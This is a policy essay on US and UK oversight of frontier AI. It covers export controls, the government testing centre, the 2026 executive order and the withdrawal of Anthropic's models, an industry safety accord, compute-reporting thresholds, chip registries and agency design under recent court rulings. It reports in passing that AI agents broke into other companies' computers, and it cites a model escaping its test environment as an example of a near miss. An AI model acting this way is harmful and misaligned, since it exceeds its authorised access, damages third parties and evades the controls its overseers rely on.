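### The same bureau's export controls

BIS has much stronger powers in its main job, controlling exports of sensitive technology. It can forbid a company from exporting a product without a licence, and Congress has exempted these decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

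A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS used these powers to issue the "AI diffusion" rule. The rule would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how many chips many other countries could buy. It would also have required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold previously used to decide who had to file a report.

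Nvidia and other companies attacked the rule. In May 2025, two days before they would have had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. The Commerce Department drafted a replacement in 2026 but then withdrew that too.

The diffusion rule is the closest example in this record of a rule adopted too early. It imposed a worldwide system based on forecasts of how countries would use chips, and BIS invited comments only after issuing it. Its supporters could reply that waiting was risky because exported chips are almost impossible to get back. The rule did not last, but BIS kept the underlying power and used it against an AI company a year later.

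### A testing centre without powers

The AI Safety Institute began in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and moved its emphasis from safety towards competitiveness and national security.

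Testing remained voluntary and became more common. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, 2026). The blogger stephenvantran (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick received authority in March to make CAISI the government's main contact with industry on testing.

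The centre did not grow to match. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, while Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory testing, puts it at $15 million. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

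This fits poorly with the theory that agencies expand whenever they can. In 2026 politicians were more worried about AI than ever, which should have been an ideal time for a testing agency to ask for money and authority. Instead, industry sources told the New York Times that the administration had "sidelined" CAISI (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). CAISI's loss of leaders and staff is closer to the other danger, that an information agency will be too weak to keep its experts.

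### How the government came to hold back models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Because criminals could also use this ability, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. When it wanted to include more companies, the White House refused and Anthropic complied, according to the blogger thezvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, although no law or order required the company to ask permission.

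By then the White House was considering a formal system. In early May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that companies should release models once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) replied that the administration had no authority to require testing and should build on CAISI's voluntary agreements.

Officials argued over the plan for weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, led the work, while David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, took his objections to the president. Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May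 because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, works as follows:

1. Several agencies develop a secret test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks and cyberdefence.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
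3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get the model early.

The order therefore gave the most important technical decision to an intelligence agency instead of CAISI, and it used demonstrated skill rather than compute as the test.

The order also contained a clause that someone worried about mission creep would want. Under that clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the clause limited only that section, and agencies kept all their existing powers under other laws.

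Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and its general-public version, Claude Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the analysis of the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who points out that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale. The company therefore had to shut the models down for everyone. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it.

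On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". In July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a full release. Anthropic got its models back online after weeks of negotiation.

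The voluntary framework that the June order called for was ready by early August, but the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

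The next change came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other companies' computers. On 29 September Trump announced an accord with leading AI companies. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to prevent unintended hacking by their systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as a way of working with the industry instead of regulating it. An executive order signed the same day told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI changed its name again to match, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super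 Intelligence (CAISSI).

In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and Wiles and has 120 days to produce recommendations. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter calls for it to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Trump had revoked a security reporting requirement less than two years earlier. The task force will also consider the effects of excessive regulation.

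The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they promised:

| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
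| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

These requirements govern conduct, so they sit higher on the ladder of powers than any report to CAISI, but they are still promises. The companies write their own standards and hire their own auditors, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Microsoft, which lets the government test its models, has not signed. A company that broke its promises would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but the accord itself sets no penalty.

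Meanwhile the testing centre was losing some of its independence. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might soften or hide findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The sources were anonymous and the arrangement is informal, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much it has changed the centre's work. The centre also no longer publishes its results, which makes political interference much harder to detect.

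### Whether voluntary testing became approval

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did, because they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so its consent was not entirely free. The think tank leans Democratic and is critical of Trump, but people with very different politics share its worry. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government could use its role in choosing early users to punish companies it disliked. Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk".

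The White House rejects this description. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, an official told CNBC that the government does not approve or reject releases, and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. The law also favours companies that want to resist a general permit system. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block such a system unless Congress had authorised it.

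The official's account is hard to accept for the summer of 2026. A company that must withdraw its product on the government's orders, and negotiate for weeks to bring it back, does not control its own release. OpenAI's case is less clear, because it might have limited GPT-5.6 anyway, as Anthropic limited Mythos in April without being told to. Still, Sam Altman announced the change as bad news and wrote that OpenAI had been planning open access.

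The testing did not become an approval process, however, because CAISI gained no power to stop a release. The company that suffered most had been letting CAISI test models since 2024. The government's leverage came from export controls, which another part of the Commerce Department administers. Even if Congress had forbidden CAISI to regulate, Commerce could still have issued the June order to Anthropic.

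While the framework is secret, it is impossible to judge whether approval has continued since the summer. The clearest evidence that it has not would be a company releasing a covered model against the government's wishes and suffering no consequences.

The secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the June order was premature. There was good evidence that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands, and a few weeks' delay could give defenders time to repair their software. But if officials had talked to Anthropic, they would have learned that it could not separate foreign users from American ones, and they could probably have found a less drastic measure within days. RANE also warns that such restrictions slow American companies and help their Chinese competitors.

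Some critics blame the lack of earlier rules. According to thezvi, the government improvised under pressure because it had refused to prepare, and an orderly review of the few most powerful models would have been better. The reporting duty in the 2023 order, which Trump revoked, had specifically covered test results on finding and exploiting software flaws. If the duty had survived and Mythos had exceeded the compute threshold, officials might have had months of warning and a staff used to reading such results. That would not have guaranteed a better decision, because Anthropic told the government and the public about Mythos even without the duty, and the government lacked a settled way of responding more than it lacked information.

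### The British institute

The United Kingdom set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its founding document stated that it would not be a regulator, and it has remained an evaluator. It tests leading models before release by agreement with the companies, publishes research and advises ministers, but it cannot delay a product. In February 2025 ministers narrowed its remit, renaming it the AI Security Institute and saying it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

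The comparison between Britain and America is evidence against the idea that more money turns evaluators into regulators. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. The British institute kept to testing, while the American government restricted models despite underfunding its own testers. A larger staff may even make it easier for an institute to keep to testing, because experts who can publish important work have less reason to want other powers.

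But the British institute has also had little chance to expand. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then repeatedly delayed the bill. Most of the companies concerned are American, and a British ministry cannot use export controls to take an American company's model offline in the rest of the world. Britain may have kept testing separate from control partly because it had less power over the companies.

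### Drift by officials or direction from the top

The same four questions apply to AI oversight bodies as to older agencies, and the answers show that little of the record since 2023 fits the simple story of a monitoring body becoming a regulator.

| Case | Powers at the start | Next main change, and who made it | Evidence at the time | Recent disaster or scare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty, 2023 | Demand reports | President Trump revoked it, 2025 | One survey of companies | No |
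| Chip diffusion rule, 2025 | License exports | Commerce dropped it, 2025 | Forecasts, and objections from industry | No |
| US testing centre, 2023 | Test by agreement | NSA received the power to decide which models count, by presidential order, 2026 | Security flaws that Mythos found | Yes |
| Access to Mythos and Fable, 2026 | Export controls under existing law | Commerce cut off foreign users, then restored access | Mostly secret | Yes |
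| White House accord, 2026 | None, as companies make promises | The task force and companies set deadlines, 2026 | Break-ins by AI agents | Yes |
| UK institute, 2023 | Test by agreement | Ministers narrowed its remit, 2025 | Not the reason for the change | No |

The order to Anthropic is the best argument that officials cause drift. Commerce used an export law as nobody had before, ten days after the president said he had no intention of creating licensing. Officials had also drafted a mandatory review before Trump chose a voluntary one, and the NSA can now set a threshold in secret. An official who would be blamed for a catastrophic cyberattack, but not for a delayed product, has an obvious reason to act this way.

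Direction by elected leaders explains more of the record. Trump's chief of staff led the work on the June order, and Trump personally postponed it, weakened it and signed it. He announced the accord and had the task force report to him. The most influential officials were political appointees he could dismiss, while the career experts in the testing centre lost leaders and publicity. The public record does not show who first proposed the order to Anthropic or whether Trump approved it in advance. If Commerce acted alone, officials deserve more of the blame than they get here.

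Both explanations also have to be modified from the form that fits the older cases. The FDA could not demand safety evidence until a disaster had happened and Congress had acted. In 2026 Congress passed no law, and the first trigger was a demonstration of what a model could do, before it had caused a disaster. A president who already has broad powers can move from testing to control in days, without the public vote that a new law requires, and can reverse course as quickly.

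A narrow statute for a monitoring agency would do little to prevent this by itself, because the officials who restrict a model may work in another part of the government. The statute would also have to specify which other agencies may see the reports and whether they may use them to restrict a company. Overly strict limits on sharing would keep warnings about a dangerous model from officials who could respond, so the law would need an emergency exception, with a published reason and quick access to a court.

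## Choosing what the agency collects and what it may do

A bill that creates a monitoring agency must specify who reports, how large a computing project must be before it has to be reported, what officials may do with the information, where in government the agency sits and how it can penalize those who fail to report. *Radical Optionality* lists reporting duties among the steps governments can take immediately, because they build the ability to regulate without creating large barriers to innovation. A drafter can limit these duties so that they are hard to expand into heavier regulation, but each limit sacrifices something, usually information, speed or expertise.

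### Who has to report

Developers are best placed to tell the agency what a training run is for, how much compute it used and what the safety tests found. They can also understate any of this, and outsiders would struggle to catch them. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had identified 33 public models that it believed took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. Where developers had published too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch often estimated it from test scores. On models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A developer could therefore report half the compute it used without being exposed by its test scores.

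Cloud providers can supply an independent figure for the number of operations a customer used by converting the chip-hours on their bills. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out large amounts of AI compute be required to verify who their customers are, much as banks must.

The conversion depends on how close to full speed the chips run. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, but at a more realistic 40% of full speed they would perform about 6 × 10²⁵. Only the first figure exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶, so the bill has to specify which one counts. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* warns that the gap between theoretical and actual performance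 is large.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that cloud providers can probably distinguish large-scale training from other work without reading a customer's code. Providers cannot currently see what data a model learned from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues would also let providers enforce the law in some cases by cutting customers off. A drafter who wants the agency only to collect information should leave out that power, because a developer that needs a provider's approval to train a model in effect needs a licence.

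Customer checks fail when a developer splits its work between providers, rents through a shell company or goes abroad. Developers with their own data centres have no outside provider, so the duty has to cover compute that a company supplies to itself. The large cloud companies also build AI, so requiring them to look closely at customers would show them what their rivals are doing. Companies that fear penalties also tend to report too much, as the banks did with their reports to FinCEN.

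The third possible source is a registry of chip owners. Few companies would need to report to it, because hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, own most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A registry would also make it harder for developers to hide training runs. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to track compute, draws on a scheme in which AI chips record snapshots of their work and developers show that each snapshot belongs to a training run that follows the rules. The scheme needs a directory of who owns which chips, because developers could otherwise train on chips that nobody knew they had.

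But a registry shows how much computing chips could do without showing how much they did. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that future chips could report that amount while keeping the rest private. Until such chips are common, a bill can combine all three sources. Chip owners could file once or twice a year, cloud providers could report only their largest customers, and developers could describe their largest runs. If a company's registered chips could have done ten times the work that anyone reported, the agency would know to question that company.

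### The fear of a surveillance state

The most ambitious recent plan for a registry comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Neither country would trust the other to keep the deal, so the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists chip tracking and an international chip registry among the ways to verify compliance.

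Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, either country would be able to halt the chips remotely. Several readers called this an Orwellian dystopia.

Scott Alexander replied later that month on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compared Plan A to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register, secure their stock and accept inspections. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they have not made the country a police state. Alexander thinks chips would be easier to regulate because fewer, larger companies make them.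 He guesses that the plan would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

He also argues that ordinary people's devices would stay out of the system. A leading AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs about $40,000, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. But if production of consumer devices approached twice its current level, Plan A would consider capping production or redesigning the chips.

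Alexander's last argument is that the government already does much of this. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check their customers, make sure those customers checked their own customers, and have a laboratory test the chips' performance. Hardly anyone objected. But he adds that these rules were conditions on a sensitive export, the planned sale of certain chips to China, and that people might reasonably object more to a registry that covers every large owner at home.

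The comparison with medicines supports regulation better than it supports monitoring alone. A pharmacy must register to handle controlled drugs, and the government can revoke that registration. Plan A also includes a remote off switch and a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander considers the ban a real drawback, and he concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop those that spread it.

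Some critics worry more about what officials could read than about who owns chips. Plan A's verification would cover the work that data centres do for their users, which includes processing people's conversations with AI. The plan includes promises about deleting consumers' data, but a government could break them while continuing to monitor.

A drafter can answer most of this by taking only the first layer of Plan A, a registry that records the number, type, location and owner of chips. Owners would notify the agency of a resale instead of asking permission, and the bill would forbid the agency to collect the content of anyone's computing. But such a registry could not verify compliance with a treaty, because it would show that a rival had chips without showing what the rival did with them.

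### How a fixed threshold goes wrong

Any reporting duty needs a minimum threshold, and a fixed number of FLOP is the simplest to write, but it catches more developers every year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing about four times a year at Anthropic and three times at OpenAI. A developer whose training runs are now a hundredth of the threshold would reach it in about five years if those runs grew 2.5 times a year, and in a little over three years if they grew four times.

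Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models this would affect. They projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
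|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The 90% interval is wide, from 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning assumed the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, faster than chip sales have grown since, so their later figures may be too high. On the other hand, their data omits many obscure models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar figure of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. It projected more than 200 by 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one.

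Falling chip prices tighten the threshold further, because cheaper training runs reach it. Alexander estimates that the price of AI chips per FLOP falls 30% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in five years. FinCEN's $10,000 threshold took half a century to lose 86% of its real value. The cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold would fall by the same percentage in about five and a half years.

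Over time, the same threshold also misses more of the models that matter, because developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. In a year it would take about 3 × 10²⁵ on the slowest estimate and less than 2 × 10²⁴ on the fastest. The agency would have to lower its threshold to keep catching that ability, even though it would have to raise it to keep the number of reports manageable.

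Developers can also make a model more capable after the main training run by letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. This uses inference-time compute instead of training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime it examined counts training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify heavy use of inference as one of four ways to build a frontier model while staying below a training threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing one.

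*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism applies most strongly to thresholds used to decide which models are safe. Mistakes matter less if a threshold is used only to decide who fills in a form, because a harmless developer caught by it loses some staff time.

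### Indexed and company-based thresholds

An indexed threshold moves with the industry. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator would note the largest model at the start of each quarter and require reports on any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. This would catch about 15 models a year (last column of their table), few enough for a small staff to study properly.

The weakness is that the threshold depends on a model's compute relative to the largest run, rather than on its danger. If the largest run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the frontier grows 4.5 times a year, the reporting line rises from 5 × 10²⁵ to about 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. A model that worried officials at the start would then fall below the line, despite being just as capable and much cheaper to copy. One company could also free its rivals from reporting by training an enormous model.

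Some researchers would instead adjust the threshold for efficiency. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) considers this adjusted measure, called "effective compute", along with tests of what a model can do and direct estimates of risk. Effective compute is closer to what the agency cares about, but someone has to estimate how much efficiency has improved. The estimates in *The Closing Window* differ by a factor of 20 after one year, so companies could easily dispute the agency's figure.

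A company-based threshold applies to any developer that spends more than a set amount on compute. It covers inference, experiments and fine-tuning as well as large training runs, so a developer can't avoid it by moving work from one to another. This broader coverage matters because, on Kumar and Manning's assumption, only 30% to 40% of AI compute goes to training released models. Accountants can also check spending more easily than outsiders can check how many FLOP a developer used.

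But money thresholds go out of date too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A threshold of $500 million a year would have missed the company in 2023, and Anthropic now spends that much in less than a week. A company-based rule would also catch large businesses whose AI is unremarkable and miss a small team with an unusually efficient method.

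For an agency that only collects information, the best compromise is probably a company-based threshold tied to total industry spending, with an indexed FLOP threshold to decide which training runs a company must describe in detail. The agency could ask companies to report their total inference compute without seeing what anyone used it for. Neither threshold would cover a small team that needed little compute. A commenter on *AI 2040* made the same objection to Plan A, arguing that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to be dangerous on modest hardware. *The Closing Window* accepts that monitoring compute would eventually stop working if a single consumer chip were enough to build a dangerous system.

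The bill also has to specify who can change the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted the government to reassess it regularly with industry, and European and American officials have had the power to raise or lower theirs. But an agency that can lower its own threshold can expand its reach without a new law. Setting the threshold by a formula in the statute avoids this. The bill could let the agency raise the threshold above the formula's result but require a vote in Congress to lower it, though Congress might then be slow to respond when small models became dangerous.

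### What officials may do with the reports

American aviation has long collected embarrassing information from people who fear punishment. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread their instructions, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning to other airlines.

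The FAA started a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA had expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker describes a mistake or hazard to NASA.
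2. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone its author for details.
3. They remove the name and send back the identifying slip, which proves that the author filed a report.
4. They add the anonymous account to a public database and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

The FAA's regulations bar it from using incident reports sent to NASA to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it normally waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional and the person reported it to NASA within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years. People have sent in more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed an author's identity. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

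The aviation reporting system would need changes to work for AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so removing a name hides the author, but only a few companies train frontier models, and anyone who saw the size and date of a training run could guess whose it was. Anonymity would work better for individual engineers who want to describe a near miss, such as a model that escaped its test environment. For company reports, the bill has to restrict how the information can be used.

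The law could let the agency publish totals, check the accuracy of a company's answers, and pass on specific warnings in an emergency. It could also forbid other agencies to use those answers as evidence against the company, except to show that it lied in the report. Those agencies could still investigate and gather their own evidence.

With this protection in place, the public might learn after a disaster that one part of the government had held proof of wrongdoing that prosecutors could not use. Companies might also report a problem early to shield it from prosecution, so the bill should protect only the report, not the underlying conduct.

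### Where the agency sits

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the best American model for an information agency that works near regulators without becoming a regulator itself. After the oil embargo of 1973, many people distrusted the government's oil figures because most of them came from the oil industry. Congress created the EIA in 1977 to collect independent figures. The EIA belongs to the Department of Energy, but its head does not need the department's permission to gather or analyse information, and no official outside the EIA has to approve the substance of its technical reports before publication.

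Companies must answer the EIA's surveys or risk fines. In almost fifty years the agency has not become an energy regulator. It helped that, as with the NTSB, other bodies were already responsible for regulation.

The history of the Energy Information Administration (EIA) also shows how promises of confidentiality can fail. In 1991 the Justice Department concluded that an older energy law required the EIA to give company-level data to other federal agencies for official purposes, which could include law enforcement. It took Congress until 2002 to pass a law letting the EIA promise respondents in some surveys that the government would use their answers only for statistics. A compute bill should include that protection from the start and override older laws on data sharing.

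In early 2024 the EIA used an emergency procedure to skip the usual public comment period and demand electricity-use figures from cryptocurrency miners, whose facilities are a kind of data centre. A mining company and a trade association sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the survey. The EIA dropped it within weeks and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. Procedural rules can therefore restrain even an agency that only collects data, though in this case the public lost information about a fast-growing use of power.

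The EIA's formal independence did not protect its staff either. The agency lost roughly a third of them in the government's 2025 cuts and cancelled that year's international forecast.

If the monitor were part of a regulator, its staff could learn from inspectors, and its warnings would reach someone with the power to act on them. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to run customer checks, partly because it already had relevant expertise. But companies would be more guarded with a regulator, and the regulator would be tempted to add a requirement each time it learned something new.

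The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring compute. These agencies could detect hidden data centres abroad that no reporting duty would cover. However, they would be poorly suited to running a domestic registry, because outsiders could rarely check their findings.

A separate statistical office inside the Commerce Department would be a sensible middle course. The department already houses the Census Bureau, which keeps the answers it collects from businesses confidential. The new office should sit outside the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports. Separation would duplicate some work. It would also slow the response to a warning unless the bill names an official who must receive the warning and reply.

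### Penalties without general rule-making

Congress can put the duty to report in the statute itself and leave the agency to administer it. The agency would then not need an open-ended clause like the one the FTC later used to regulate whole industries. It would still need several powers, but the bill can limit each one.

| Power | How to limit it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Write report forms | Congress lists every subject, and the agency chooses only format and dates | A useful new question has to wait for Congress |
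| Inspect records and sites | Only to check whether a report is true, with a court order if the company refuses | A determined liar gains time to hide evidence |
| Fine companies | Congress fixes the scale, and a court imposes the fine | Cases may take years |
| Demand follow-up answers | Only on a listed subject, with a limit on the number of requests | Investigators may run out of questions before they understand a problem |

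The fines have to matter to very large companies. A penalty of $10,000 a day would equal what Anthropic currently spends on compute in about eight seconds. A fine set as a percentage of a company's annual compute spending would remain significant as the industry grew. It should rise with the length of the delay and be much higher for deliberate lies than for honest errors. Fines for honest errors should be low enough that companies do not send the agency unnecessary reports to protect themselves.

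The Supreme Court has restricted agencies' use of their own judges, according to Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials*, so a court should impose the fine. The Justice Department could bring the case on the agency's behalf. The people who collect the data would then not be the ones who prosecute, but an administration friendly to a company could decline to sue.

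The bill should also forbid the agency from making anyone change, delay or seek approval for a model. The ban has to cover the whole statute, unlike the narrower clause in President Trump's June 2026 order. The ban would leave the agency unable to stop a dangerous training run it could see happening. Congress can prepare for that case with a separate trigger for stronger powers, and it can put a sunset clause on the agency's own powers.

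### What the courts now allow

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) began with a dispute about monitoring. A federal agency required herring fishermen to pay for the observers on their boats, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, although the law did not clearly let it charge them. Under the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means.

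A monitoring agency can therefore no longer count on a vague statute to win in court. But Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, and judges will respect the grant. If a bill lets the agency collect "any other information it considers necessary", *Loper Bright* will do little to restrain it, so the drafter has to leave such phrases out.

The major-questions doctrine limits larger expansions of an agency's power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance. The EPA could not use an old clause in the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. A court would very probably apply the same reasoning to an agency that tried to turn a reporting duty into a licensing requirement for frontier AI. The doctrine offers less protection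 against small steps, such as a longer questionnaire, and judges have no fixed test for when a question is major.

Lower courts also read the FTC's powers more narrowly than they did when it began making rules for whole industries. In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on agreements that stop workers from joining competitors. The judge held that the clause the FTC had relied on since the 1960s did not authorise such a rule.

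All this makes bureaucratic drift harder, but Congress can still expand an agency's mandate by law. Lawsuits are also slow, and the FAA's unlawful drone register lasted about seventeen months before a court struck it down. Stricter courts also leave an agency less room to adapt its old powers to a danger Congress did not foresee.

The third ruling affects who controls the agency. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the FTC, without any of the causes the law required. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of such commissions from being fired without cause. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies, and that the president must be able to dismiss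 anyone who exercises that power.

On the same day, the court ruled against the administration in a narrower case about the Federal Reserve. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that the government had not let the Fed official argue her case before Trump fired her.

After *Slaughter*, an agency that only collects and reports information might still be allowed a head whom the president cannot remove at will. The majority noted that an earlier decision had distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to make laws, and it declined to settle where executive power ends. Limiting the agency to collecting and reporting could therefore give it some independence.

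The opening is narrow. The majority's examples of executive rule-making included the FTC's power to decide what documents companies must supply before a merger. An agency that writes its own questionnaire exercises a similar power, which gives Congress another reason to list the questions itself. The power to fine companies would also weaken the agency's claim to protection. Justice Thomas did not join this part of the opinion, and no court has yet ruled on an agency like this.

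Together, the three rulings make it harder for officials to stretch the agency's powers and easier for a president to direct the agency. Since presidents and their appointees drove most of the changes in American AI oversight after 2023, the second effect may matter more. Even statisticians can lose their jobs over unwelcome figures, as the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics did in August 2025, when Trump fired her hours after the bureau published a weak jobs report.

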